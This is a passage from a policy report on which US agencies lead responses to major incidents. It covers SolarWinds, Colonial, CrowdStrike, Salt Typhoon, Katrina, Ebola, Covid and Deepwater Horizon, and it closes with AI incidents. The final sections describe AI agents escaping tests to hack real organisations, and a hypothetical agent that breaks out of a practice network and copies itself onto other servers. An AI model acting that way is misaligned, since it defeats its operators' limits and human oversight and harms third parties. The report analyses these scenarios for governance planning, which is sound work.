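This is hard to reconcile with PPD-41, under which an incident's significance depends on its likely harm, not on how new the malware is or who repairs the computers. Sonya Proctor of TSA, on the same panel, agreed with the subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, that the attack met the definition of a significant incident. Two witnesses from the same department gave opposite answers five weeks after the attack. Because PPD-41's formal lead roles apply only to significant incidents, the FBI and CISA were following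 its division of work although they were not required to.

Members of both parties criticised the White House. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full committee, objected to Energy's lead and to the missing designation. In *Joint Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Chairman Bennie G. Thompson*, Thompson (2021) argued that the government had carefully written its response plans and ought to follow them. Garbarino observed that the next ransomware attack would hit another industry and asked whether a different department would then be in charge. Goldstein said only that the government needed to explain clearly how it manages such incidents.

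The committee oversees Homeland Security and had an obvious interest in keeping the lead there, so its preference for CISA deserves somewhat less weight. Garbarino's question was still a good one. The committee could not ask the FBI, which had led the investigation but declined to attend. Because the lead was divided, Congress had to question each agency separately about its own part.

### The CrowdStrike outage

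On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software by sending them a faulty update. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart normally and technicians had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines, banks, hospitals and some emergency call centres lost computer systems. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million, while the insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft.

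On a plain reading, PPD-41 applied even without an attacker, because the update reached the computers through a network and made them unavailable. Officials could easily have judged the outage significant as well, since it caused billions of dollars in losses and took down emergency call centres, but they announced no such finding and no UCG.

The government did not publicly name a lead. CrowdStrike and Microsoft produced the repair instructions. CISA passed them on, told the public that the cause was not malicious, and warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion with fraudulent emails. White House staff contacted CrowdStrike and collected updates on each affected sector through the day. The Department of Transportation used its own consumer protection powers to investigate how Delta had treated stranded passengers. A CrowdStrike executive was the witness at a House cybersecurity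 subcommittee hearing that September, where members mainly asked how the company had tested its update.

Much of PPD-41's structure is of little use when there is no attacker. The FBI has nobody to pursue once it has ruled out a crime, and ODNI has no adversary to study. Only asset response remains, so CISA becomes the lead almost by default. In this case, however, CISA could not fix the software and had to rely on the company that broke it.

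The informal approach seems to have been good enough, but the conditions were easy. CrowdStrike identified its own mistake within hours, admitted it publicly and knew how to reverse it. If the company had been unsure for several days whether the cause was a fault or sabotage, the FBI and CISA would both have had a claim to lead the response. The outage does not show how well they would have handled that situation.

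### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers backed by the Chinese state, broke into American telephone companies. Press reports revealed the intrusions in September 2024. The hackers had probably been inside for up to two years by then, according to ITIF's *Salt Typhoon Exposes US Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2025). They may have been after the systems the companies use for court-approved wiretaps, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). They also compromised data from thousands of users, including Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then candidates.

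The formal arrangement came into use fairly quickly. On 8 October the White House gathered the deputy heads of the main agencies to set up a UCG, according to The Nightly's *White House forms emergency team to deal with China espionage hack*. Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024) reports that the group was meeting daily by December.

The results were poor. In October neither the government nor the companies knew how the hackers had first got in, which made it hard to get them out. In early December Neuberger said the hackers were still inside the networks, The Record reported. The number of American companies known to be affected rose from at least three in October to eight, then to nine on 27 December, according to the Associated Press's *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says* (2024).

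ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wrote in February 2025 that officials had struggled to respond effectively. Nearly a year after agencies identified the breach, Just Security's *What It Takes to Stop the Next Salt Typhoon* found no sign that anyone had fully dealt with it and judged the country's cybersecurity weaker than before.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents, began an official review of Salt Typhoon but never finished it. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The government does not appear to have published any other assessment of how this UCG performed.

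Private companies owned the networks, and the hackers were skilled and had had a long time to establish themselves. These facts explain the failure better than the divided lead does, and neither ITIF nor Just Security traced it to a dispute between the FBI and CISA. Salt Typhoon shows that a UCG can form promptly, meet every day and still fail to remove an intruder.

### Did the divided lead hold?

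PPD-41's division of roles between the FBI and CISA worked well. In all three attacks, the FBI investigated while CISA warned and helped other organisations, and there is no public record of a serious dispute between them over those roles. The main problems were that information moved slowly, companies did not want help, and CISA lacked staff.

The weak point was overall leadership, which PPD-41 does not assign. In SolarWinds the White House put its own official over the three lead agencies, and in Colonial it made a fourth agency, Energy, the lead. Defenders of PPD-41 can fairly count this gap as a strength, because it let the President choose a leader after seeing what kind of harm had occurred. A fixed lead agency would have suited one event and not the other. Energy was a sensible choice for a fuel shortage but would have been a strange one for Russian espionage. CISA was well placed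 to help agencies remove Orion but could not have found petrol for the East Coast.

Clarke said at the Colonial hearing that a plan is useful only if the government is ready to carry it out "at a moment's notice". Agencies and companies can't rehearse with a leader the White House chooses only after an incident begins. In the Colonial case, officials had a team working within hours, so speed was not really the problem. They took much longer to make clear who was leading the SolarWinds response, though that response was also unusual because it spanned a change of president.

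Salt Typhoon also spanned a presidential transition. Neuberger had been the public face of both responses, and she left with the Biden administration before the second was finished. People who defend the flexibility of leading from the White House tend to overlook this drawback. A president's own advisers generally leave when the president does, while most staff at the FBI and CISA stay on.

Officials have just as much latitude in deciding when to use the formal arrangement. The White House convened UCGs, PPD-41's main coordinating bodies, for SolarWinds, Exchange and Salt Typhoon, all intrusions that officials linked to foreign governments. It announced none for Colonial, which led to a fuel shortage, or CrowdStrike, which was a software fault. Those two events disrupted ordinary life the most, and both plausibly met the written test for a significant incident, but officials improvised the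 responses.

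## What did confusion over who leads cost in other crises?

Official inquiries have linked unclear leadership to delays of one to three days in particular federal operations. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, it delayed the evacuation of the New Orleans Superdome by about 24 hours, according to one FEMA official. In January 2020, the first Americans flown home from Wuhan spent two days on a military base without a federal quarantine order, and the staff looking after them received inconsistent safety advice for three days. Investigators also blamed confusion for delays, some of them fatal, in evacuating hospitals after Katrina. There appears to be no official estimate of the total deaths or financial losses caused by unclear leadership in either emergency, or in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 or the American Ebola cases of 2014.

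All four emergencies also involved poor planning, shortages or bad decisions, which would have done harm under any leader. The cyber cases give little help in separating that harm from the harm caused by confusion over who led, because nobody measured the effects of that confusion after SolarWinds or Colonial Pipeline.

### Hurricane Katrina: two people in charge

When Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, the National Response Plan, the forerunner of today's National Response Framework, had been fully in force for about four months. The Stafford Act already required the President to appoint a Federal Coordinating Officer after declaring a disaster, and that officer had traditionally led federal work on the ground. The plan added a second post, the Principal Federal Official, whom the Secretary of Homeland Security would choose.

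The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs examined the two posts in *Failures in National Response Plan*, a chapter of its 2006 report on Hurricane Katrina. The plan called the Principal Federal Official "the lead federal official" but gave that person no power to direct the Coordinating Officer. A House select committee noted in its report, *A Failure of Initiative*, that only the Coordinating Officer could commit federal money. Bruce Baughman, who ran Alabama's emergency agency, told senators that Louisiana had "two people in charge" and that their roles were unclear.

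Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, named FEMA's director, Michael Brown, as Principal Federal Official on 30 August, the day after Hurricane Katrina made landfall. Chertoff later called Brown his "battlefield commander", although the post gave him no power of command. Brown had not taken the required training, and he kept running FEMA, which the National Response Plan did not allow him to do while holding the post.

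Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard soon replaced Brown and began directing operations from New Orleans. Meanwhile, William Lokey, the Coordinating Officer for Louisiana, worked with state officials in Baton Rouge, and a military task force under General Russel Honoré took requests directly from local parishes. Jeff Smith, deputy head of Louisiana's emergency office, counted three separate federal commands. PBS (2006) reported that GAO investigators also found "multiple chains of command" and confusion over who should be told about requests for help.

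The Superdome evacuation is the best-documented delay. According to the House committee, Phil Parr of FEMA and a Louisiana National Guard officer spent most of the night of 30 August planning a helicopter evacuation. They expected to start on Wednesday morning and finish in 30 hours. But Governor Kathleen Blanco had told the head of the state's National Guard to ask Honoré for active-duty troops, and he did so without FEMA's knowledge. The Guard's head then told its officers at the stadium to stop planning because Honoré would take charge. Parr testified that people got out 24 hours later than they would have under the original plan.

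That figure comes from someone who helped write the abandoned plan, and it assumes the helicopters would have flown on schedule. The state also started the confusion by bypassing FEMA. A clearer federal lead would have helped only if Honoré had sent the request back through FEMA.

The House committee also linked poor command to other serious harm, though it did not measure that harm. Army and FEMA officials inspected hospitals, promised to return and never did, which delayed the evacuation of patients. Rescuers saved many people from the water, but agencies had not agreed where to take them, and some of those rescued waited for days on high ground without food or water. According to the Senate committee, the plan put the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice jointly in charge of public safety without dividing the work between them. The committee concluded that this contributed to the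 late arrival of federal law enforcement.

Separate commands did not always do harm. Bruce Jones, the Coast Guard captain in charge of air operations, told House investigators that running two commands for air rescue had shared the work effectively. Even Lokey, whose authority Honoré had bypassed, praised the general for getting things moving.

### Katrina's late decisions

Chertoff made several important decisions late, though his authority to make most of them was clear. On 30 August he declared Katrina an "incident of national significance", the plan's term for an event that needed a coordinated federal response. The House committee argued that he should have done so three days earlier, but the Senate committee found the declaration redundant because President Bush's emergency declaration of 27 August had automatically given the storm that status. The delay therefore probably did little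 harm in itself, though it suggests that Chertoff's office did not know the plan well.

Chertoff's delay in convening the Interagency Incident Management Group, senior officials who would work out several days ahead what the response would need, probably mattered more. White House staff pressed for a meeting over the weekend before landfall, but he did not convene the group until about 36 hours after the storm hit. FEMA's teams began planning to bring in buses and boats only on Tuesday evening, and these did not arrive in large numbers until Thursday. The House committee thought the group might have started that work before landfall, but conceded that "we will never know" what it would have done.

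Chertoff also never used the plan's annex for catastrophes, which would have let agencies send help without waiting for states to ask. His department argued that the annex was for disasters that came with little or no notice, but the Senate committee found no such limit in the annex's text. Chertoff clearly had the authority to make this disputed decision, so a better division of roles would not have changed it.

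The White House's own review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), also pointed to causes beyond the division of roles. According to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006), the review concluded that inexperienced managers and a lack of planning, discipline and leadership had contributed to the federal failures, but it did not assign blame.

One planning failure did happen because there was no one to settle a dispute between departments. By late 2004, FEMA officials had almost finished a supplement to the catastrophe annex that listed, hour by hour, what each agency should send. Every agency approved it except the Defense Department, which was concerned about who would pay for certain medical care. The departments resolved the matter around 6 September 2005, eight days after Katrina's landfall and apparently only after the White House stepped in. The Senate committee thought the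 supplement might have sped up deliveries, but doubted that it would have been enough for a storm of this scale.

Louisiana and Mississippi offer a rough comparison, because both worked under the same plan with the same two overlapping posts. In Mississippi, federal and state managers had a working joint command after two or three days of what they called chaos. Their counterparts in Louisiana did not agree on joint priorities until 11 September or write a joint action plan until 14 September, 16 days after landfall.

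The managers in Mississippi credited earlier training and the good relationship between William Carwile, the federal Coordinating Officer, and the state's emergency director. Louisiana had to bring in a consultant after the storm hit to teach state staff the basics of incident command. The Senate committee considered this lack of training perhaps the most important reason for the failure there. But Louisiana also had a flooded city, an emergency office of fewer than 50 people and worse communications, so comparing the two states doesn't show how much training mattered.

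About three weeks after naming Allen Principal Federal Official, the government removed the overlap by also making him Coordinating Officer for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. That clarified who led in Louisiana but disrupted an arrangement that already worked in Mississippi, where Carwile lost his position as Coordinating Officer. Carwile told Senate investigators that Allen had paid no attention to Mississippi until then. According to the House committee, the change prompted Carwile, one of FEMA's most respected officers, to resign.

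### Ebola: a coordinator named midway

During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, President Obama tried to fix the leadership problem by appointing a coordinator at the White House. On 30 September doctors confirmed that Thomas Eric Duncan, who had flown from Liberia to Dallas, had the disease. Duncan died on 8 October, and two nurses who treated him became infected. Members of Congress called for one person to take charge, and on 17 October Obama chose Ron Klain, a lawyer who had been chief of staff to two vice presidents.

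By then the most serious mistakes in Dallas had happened. The hospital had sent Duncan home on his first visit, although he had a fever and had recently been in West Africa. The nurses had worked with protective equipment and guidance that left some of their skin exposed. The second nurse had flown home from Cleveland with a slightly raised temperature after calling the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which did not stop her. These were errors of diagnosis, guidance and judgement, and appointing Klain two weeks earlier might not have prevented them.

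The delay in cleaning Duncan's flat was more administrative. Four people who had been staying with him remained quarantined there with his soiled bedding until 3 October, partly because contractors lacked permits to transport the waste. A coordinator might have resolved the permit problem sooner, but no public inquiry appears to have worked out how much of the delay came from confusion over leadership.

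Klain's appointment also did not give the federal government control over the states. A week later, New York and New Jersey announced stricter quarantine rules for returning health workers than federal guidance recommended. New Jersey then kept a nurse, Kaci Hickox, in isolation for about three days, although she tested negative. Governors have their own quarantine powers, and a White House coordinator cannot overrule them.

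No one else caught Ebola in the United States after Klain took the job. That is weak evidence that his appointment worked, because the country had very few cases and hospitals had already changed their procedures. He left in February 2015, and the government did not make the post a permanent part of its plans. Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced in October 2026, is another White House group created for a problem that involves several departments.

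### Covid-19: three agencies and 1,100 passengers

The clearest case of a disputed lead occurred within a single department at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Between 28 January and 17 February 2020, the government brought home about 1,100 Americans from the area around Wuhan and from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship docked in Japan. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) quarantined them at five military bases. GAO's *HHS Should Clarify Agency Roles for Emergency Return of U.S. Citizens* (2021) describes how three parts of HHS each understood the operation differently.

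The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) normally runs the repatriation programme for Americans who return from abroad in an emergency. The Office of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) handles the medical side of disasters, and the CDC issues quarantine orders. ACF began preparing for the flights from Wuhan on 25 January. But according to ACF, HHS's lawyers decided that the flights were an "evacuation" followed by a quarantine, which put them under the CDC's authority. The CDC told GAO that no one had informed it of this decision. None of the three agencies could explain to GAO how an evacuation differed from a repatriation, or which plan applied to an evacuation.

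The first flight landed at March Air Reserve Base in California on 29 January. ASPR took operational control that day, but its management team did not leave for the base until 31 January. ASPR staff already at the base believed they were supporting the other two agencies, while ACF, the CDC and the State Department all believed ASPR was in charge. ACF and ASPR staff expected the CDC to take responsibility for preventing infection, but CDC officials said each agency was responsible for its own people.

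HHS told GAO that because roles were unclear, CDC staff gave inconsistent and informal advice on preventing infection for the first three days. People doing the same work wore different protective equipment. An ACF official told staff to remove theirs before meeting the passengers, to avoid "bad optics". That instruction would have been a bad decision even if it had been clear who was in charge.

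The cause of the two-day wait for a quarantine order is less certain. GAO listed the wait among the consequences of confusion over who led, but the CDC had chosen to start with a 72-hour voluntary quarantine because Chinese and American officials had screened the passengers before they left. The CDC issued a federal order only after one passenger tried to leave the base and the local county ordered that person to stay. A single lead agency might also have started with a voluntary quarantine.

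The confusion put people at risk but caused no known infections at the base. ACF reported that none of the passengers on that first flight tested positive, and it did not suspect that any of its staff had caught the disease. Across all the Wuhan flights, doctors diagnosed three of the 808 passengers with the disease. The confusion could have done far more harm if the first flight had carried an infected person.

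Not every dispute reflected doubt about who could decide. When some Diamond Princess passengers tested positive on the way to the airport, ASPR's leaders allowed them to fly home with the others. This went against the CDC's guidance, and ASPR's own field staff warned it was unsafe. State Department officials said the CDC's leaders had agreed, but the CDC denied this. GAO did not report whether anyone caught the virus on board.

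GAO reviewed HHS's pandemic exercises from 2005 to 2019 and found none that included bringing Americans home. HHS accepted GAO's recommendations to clarify roles and practise them, but GAO still listed both as open in January 2026, six years after the flights. By then, ACF had written new plans and obtained the CDC's agreement. ACF also maintained that ASPR had no role in emergency repatriations, but had not shown that ASPR agreed.

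### Covid-19: moving the national lead

The overall federal lead changed several times in the first months of the pandemic. The dates below come from *FEMA’s Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, Congressional Research Service, 2022).

| Date in 2020 | Who led |
|---|---|
| 29 January | HHS Secretary Alex Azar, as chair of a White House task force |
| 26 February | Vice President Mike Pence led the whole response, while Azar still chaired the task force |
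| 13 March | HHS remained the lead agency, with FEMA coordinating disaster aid |
| 18–20 March | FEMA became the lead agency, while HHS kept the public health response |
| May and June | HHS took back the remaining task forces and some supply work |

FEMA had never been known to lead the response to a public health emergency. The government's 2018 pandemic plan gave HHS the overall lead, and so did HHS's Covid-19 version, released on 13 March, less than a week before the change. The Covid-19 version did allow for FEMA to help coordinate the wider response. But in early March FEMA still described its role as supporting HHS and had no plans for a disaster declaration. It declined to testify at a House hearing on the response because it thought it had little to contribute.

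After the change, HHS moved eight task forces to FEMA's coordination centre. They covered subjects such as testing, laboratory work and medical supplies, which did not match how FEMA organised its own staff, so the two structures ran side by side. FEMA later reported that its headquarters staff did not clearly understand what the task forces did or what the new Unified Coordination Group above them was responsible for.

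The Homeland Security inspector general attributed some of the trouble to FEMA, which had no guidance that clearly set out roles for leading the federal response (DHS OIG 2021). FEMA's decision not to update its plans during the emergency also hindered coordination. The problem recurred when work moved back to HHS. In September 2020, GAO urged HHS and FEMA to write down immediately who was responsible for which parts of the medical supply chain.

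None of these reviewers calculated how many days the transfer delayed the response, or how many people it harmed. FEMA had spent about $90 billion on the pandemic by the end of 2021, but there appears to be no estimate of how much of that went to work duplicated or delayed because roles were unclear. A shortage of swabs, chemicals and other supplies was a more direct cause of slow test results.

The transfer may have helped. Representative Xochitl Torres Small complained that the White House had put FEMA at a disadvantage by waiting more than six weeks to give it the lead. California's emergency director said at the same hearing that FEMA had been "incredibly responsive" given how late it took over. FEMA had ten regional offices with established links to the states, and HHS needed that kind of help. If Torres Small was right, the mistake was making the change so late, and keeping HHS in the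 lead would have been worse.

### Deepwater Horizon: a clear lead that people still doubted

Federal law decides in advance who leads the response to an oil spill. After the Exxon Valdez disaster, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which requires the President to direct the clean-up of any spill that poses a substantial threat to public health or welfare. The National Contingency Plan, the government's plan for such spills, gives that job to a federal on-scene coordinator, who comes from the Coast Guard on the coast and generally from the Environmental Protection Agency inland. Unlike a lead agency under PPD-41, the coordinator can give orders to the company responsible for the spill, which must also pay for the clean-up.

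The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. The Coast Guard led the federal response from the start. On 29 April the Secretary of Homeland Security declared a "spill of national significance", which allowed her to add a national commander. She chose Thad Allen, who had taken over the Katrina response five years earlier.

Many people still doubted that the government was in charge. Under the plan, BP, which was responsible for the well, worked inside the joint command and carried out much of the response itself, so it looked to many residents and reporters as though BP was making the decisions. More than five weeks after the explosion, Obama still had to insist at a press conference that the federal government was in control.

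State and local officials objected for a different reason. The presidential commission on the spill reported in 2011 that they knew the Stafford Act system, in which governors lead and the federal government supports them, and that many had not expected a plan that put a Coast Guard officer above them. Louisiana's leaders pressed for their own measures, and officials along the coast competed for floating barriers called boom. The commission found that responders sometimes placed boom to satisfy politicians rather than to stop the most oil.

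Louisiana's sand barriers are the clearest example with a known cost. Governor Bobby Jindal wanted to build long banks of sand offshore to catch the oil. Federal experts doubted that crews could finish them in time, but the government approved part of the plan under heavy political pressure, and BP agreed to pay $360 million. The commission's staff found that the barriers caught little more than 1,000 barrels of the roughly 4.9 million that escaped from the well. As a spill defence, they were largely a waste of money, but this was more because the people with the authority to refuse gave way than because no one knew who had it.

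Oil flowed for 87 days because neither BP nor the government had proven equipment ready to close a damaged well about 1,500 metres under water. This was the greatest harm, and it had nothing to do with the choice of lead. The Coast Guard could give BP orders, but it depended on BP and its contractors for the equipment and much of the engineering knowledge. An agency dealing with an AI company's malfunctioning system could easily depend on that company in the same way.

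Because the lead for the Deepwater Horizon clean-up was fixed in advance, the Coast Guard did not have to argue with another agency over who should direct it. Responders had also trained under the same plan for smaller spills. It is impossible to know how much worse the response would have been without those rules. But the rules did not make local officials accept the Coast Guard's lead, and responders needed equipment that did not exist.

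### How much blame does unclear leadership deserve?

The four cases may overstate how often unclear leadership causes failure, because governments rarely hold long inquiries into responses that went well. The CrowdStrike outage, where an informal response was enough, is a counterexample, and there may be many similar cases that nobody investigated. None of these inquiries compared the failures with such cases, which would be necessary to estimate how often an unclear lead does serious harm.

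A severe disaster can also cause the confusion that investigators later blame for its severity. Katrina flooded command posts and cut off telephones, so officials could not have run an orderly response even if their roles had been perfectly defined on paper. As the House committee put it, "overwhelmed organizations cannot achieve unity of command." The storm's damage therefore caused some of the disorder that slowed relief in Louisiana.

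The Wuhan flights did much less harm, but they are the strongest evidence in the four cases that a disputed lead can cause trouble by itself. The agencies had working telephones, a few days' warning and a limited number of passengers to look after, yet they gave inconsistent safety advice for three days. HHS itself attributed this to unclear roles.

Hindsight can make other delays look more avoidable than they were. Investigators judged the responses to Katrina and Covid-19 already knowing that the levees in New Orleans had failed and that the virus had spread across the country. Their criticism of the delays in Katrina is still fair, because forecasters had predicted a direct hit two days ahead and officials had studied that exact scenario. It is less fair to the CDC officials who chose a voluntary quarantine in January 2020, when they knew little about how the virus spread.

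Many of the reviewers also had an interest in the result. The White House examined its own performance after Katrina. FEMA's *COVID-19 Initial Assessment Report* (2021) covered only FEMA's part in the response during the first nine months of 2020. The Democratic majority staff of the Senate homeland security committee reviewed the response that Trump had begun, and concluded that the government had repeated the four kinds of failure the committee had found after Katrina (HSGAC, 2022). Even they listed poor leadership as only one of the four, alongside inadequate preparation, bad decisions and support systems that broke down.

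Naming a lead agency in advance would probably have prevented some of the confusion on the Wuhan flights. It would have helped much less during Katrina, when the government had a plan but few people had learned it. In April 2005, the Department of Homeland Security tested the new plan in a large exercise with simulated attacks in New Jersey and Connecticut. Participants were confused about the roles of the Principal Federal Official and the Federal Coordinating Officer. The department did little to resolve this confusion in the more than four months before the storm.

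## Who would lead today, for each kind of AI incident?

As of December 2026, the FBI would lead the investigation of almost any AI incident that looks like a crime, and CISA would lead the effort to help victims if the incident damages computers. HHS would lead the medical response to a biological attack. No plan is specific to AI control incidents, in which AI agents act without instructions. PPD-41 applies if the AI agents harm a computer system. Otherwise, the President or the agencies have to choose a lead, and the default is the Secretary of Homeland Security.

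These answers come from plans that are older than the White House's AI decisions of 2026.

| Kind of incident | Instrument | Who leads | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by people using AI | PPD-41 | FBI (investigation), CISA (help for victims), ODNI (intelligence) | Nobody has the job of dealing with the model the attackers used |
| Theft of model weights | PPD-41 | FBI, CISA and ODNI, as above | Nobody leads on what the thief could do with the model |
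| AI-assisted biological attack | Biological Incident Annex | HHS (health), FBI (investigation) | A dangerous model that has not yet made anyone ill |
| Malfunction in finance or infrastructure | Sector arrangements, plus PPD-41 if computers fail | Treasury, Energy or another sector agency works with its industry | One failure across several sectors |
| AI control incident | PPD-41 if it harms computers; otherwise PPD-44 or HSPD-5 | FBI, CISA and ODNI, or whoever the President picks | Payments, messages and other acts that leave computers unharmed |

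### Cyberattacks and stolen models

If criminals use an AI system to break into a hospital's network, PPD-41 applies as it would to any other network intrusion, because it defines a cyber incident by the harm to computers and information.

But AI could make it harder to tell whether an incident meets the threshold. PPD-41 lets officials treat a "group of related cyber incidents" as one significant incident. If forty unconnected gangs used the same model to attack forty small companies in a week, each attack might fall below level 3. PPD-41 does not specify whether a shared tool makes attacks "related", but officials could reasonably decide that it does, since one change to the model might stop all forty gangs.

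Under PPD-41, nobody is responsible for getting that change made. The company that runs the model can close the attackers' accounts, search its records for other victims and tighten its safeguards. But the federal duties in PPD-41 mostly concern victims and organisations at risk of becoming victims, and the model's developer may be neither. The FBI can get the developer's records with a warrant or subpoena. If the attackers run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, no company can cut them off.

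Theft of model weights fits PPD-41 well at first. The weights are information on a computer system, and copying them over a network breaches their confidentiality. In *AI Incident Management*, their slides for a workshop at NIST, Raunak and Cihon (2026) also class model theft as a cybersecurity incident, along with poisoned training data and attacks on the cloud servers that AI systems use.

However, CISA's help is designed to protect and restore a victim's systems, and a developer whose model has been stolen may have nothing to restore, because its own copy still works. The danger is what the thief does with the stolen copy. ODNI's role comes closest to addressing that danger, because intelligence support includes work to weaken an adversary's capabilities. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, might be better at judging what the stolen model can do, but PPD-41 gives it no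 part in the response.

A rival can also copy many of a model's abilities without taking the weights. In this method, called distillation, the rival collects the model's answers to many questions and trains another model on them. Raunak and Cihon list distillation to build an uncensored model as a form of misuse, separately from theft. If the rival used ordinary paid accounts, it is doubtful that anyone compromised a computer, so PPD-41 may not apply. As with theft, an adversary could end up running a capable model that has no safeguards.

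It is also unclear which sector agency would speak for the developer, because AI is not one of the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors. The closest sector is information technology, which the annex to the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lists under Homeland Security. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants AI to become a sector with CISA as its lead agency for cyber threats. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that any attempt to name a federal lead for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war.

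### A biological attack

The plan for an AI-assisted biological attack is the Biological Incident Annex, one of the five annexes to FEMA's operational plan. It covers natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. HHS leads the public health and medical response, a role Congress wrote into law in 2006. The FBI leads the criminal investigation if the outbreak may have been deliberate, and the Department of Agriculture leads on animal and crop diseases. FEMA coordinates wider federal help if the President declares an emergency under the Stafford Act.

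HHS would usually start work before the FBI, because doctors see patients before anyone has a suspect. In 1984 members of a religious sect in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. About a year later, they learned it was an attack when the sect's leader accused his own aides. An attack planned with a chatbot's help could also look like an ordinary outbreak.

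The FBI and the CDC have since written a joint handbook for investigating suspicious outbreaks, so the two leads have prepared to work together. Their aims can still conflict, because the FBI may want to keep a suspect unaware of the investigation while HHS needs to warn doctors quickly.

AI's part in the attack would matter little for treating the sick, but it would matter for preventing another attack. If a model gave the attacker real help, someone would have to find out whether it would also help others, and whether any of them have already asked. The annex deals with disease and does not appear to give anyone that task. The FBI would probably take it on, because it could demand the developer's records for its criminal case.

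The annex also helps little before anyone is ill. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats, considers a scenario in which users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. If the FBI knows who they are, it can act, since preparing such a weapon is already a crime. But if researchers discover that a popular model will give anyone usable instructions, there may be no patient or suspect. It would then be unclear which agency should call the developer, even though the danger would be easiest to remove at that point.

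### Failures in finance and infrastructure

When an AI system fails and disrupts an industry, the first federal contact is the sector agency. For finance, that is the Treasury, which chairs the committee that financial regulators use to coordinate in an emergency. But the Treasury lacks most of the powers it would need. The Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading, for example, and the Federal Reserve can lend to banks short of cash.

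Ordinary trading software has already caused failures of this kind. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unwanted share orders that cost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour, and two regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. In both cases the worst was over before a group of federal officials could have met, so a lead agency could have helped only with the aftermath. An AI failure that lasted for days because many banks relied on the same model would have no close precedent.

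PPD-41 would also cover some malfunctions, as it could have covered the CrowdStrike outage. It probably would not cover a trading system that buys the wrong shares, because every computer involved would still be working.

One model could fail in several sectors at once. If the failure counted as a significant cyber incident and officials formed a Unified Coordination Group, the agencies responsible for those sectors would all join it. Otherwise, officials would choose a lead agency under PPD-44 or HSPD-5.

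These agencies may not be well prepared. They had to submit initial assessments of AI risks in their sectors by January 2024, but GAO found gaps in Homeland Security's guidance for the assessments, including on how to identify potential risks and judge their level. GAO recommended that the department fix the guidance quickly.

### When an AI system acts on its own

NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident in guidance that followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Meeting that definition does not by itself trigger any lead role under PPD-41, because officials would still have to show that the event was a cyber incident.

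| | Cyber incident (PPD-41) | AI control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) |
|---|---|---|
| Part played by the computer or AI system | Target | Source |
| What has to happen | Actual or imminent harm to computers, the information on them or infrastructure they control | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight |
| Does it have to involve a network? | Yes | No |
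| Does an attack by a person count? | Yes | No, even if the attacker hijacks an agent |
| Does a near miss count? | An exploitable flaw may count | No, it has a separate definition |
| Main use | Deciding how federal agencies respond | Helping companies prepare |

The three agencies point out that control incidents and cybersecurity incidents overlap but are "not coextensive". They compare their own definition with one from federal information security law, which is broader than PPD-41's and also counts violations of security policies or acceptable use policies. A company's rules for its agents could easily qualify as such policies, so a large share of control incidents would also be cybersecurity incidents under that definition. PPD-41, which assigns the lead, has no such clause, so its definition overlaps less with control incidents than the agencies' comparison suggests.

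NSA (2026) blurred the distinction further in its press release by describing control incidents as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". Unlike the joint definition, this description would include an agent that a criminal has hijacked and exclude an incident with no effect outside the company. NSA's three examples are bypassing network restrictions, moving sensitive data and breaking into systems. An official who read only the press release could easily assume that every control incident is a cyber incident and that PPD-41 will always apply.

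### A break-in, a payment and a false warning

Suppose an AI company tests an agent's hacking skills on a practice network. Nobody told the agent to leave that network, but it finds a way onto the internet and breaks into a delivery firm's servers. This is a control incident for the AI company and a cyber incident for the delivery firm, because an intruder has reached the firm's computers and data.

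PPD-41 covers the break-in, and if the likely harm is serious enough, the FBI, CISA and ODNI become the formal leads. CISA's work would be much the same as after any other intrusion, because the delivery firm still has to remove the intruder and close the security gap it used, which other firms may share.

The FBI's position changes once it learns that no person intended the break-in. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies only if someone gained access intentionally. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether that Act, consumer protection rules or a new law should apply to AI companies whose agents hack others, and existing law may not give a clear answer.

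That uncertainty would not stop the FBI from opening an investigation, since it would naturally suspect a human attacker first, but it could make later steps harder. In April 2021 a court allowed the FBI to delete back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of private Exchange email servers. If a runaway agent had copied itself onto other companies' servers, prosecutors might struggle to get a similar warrant without evidence of a crime. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to pay particular attention to channels through which agents could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

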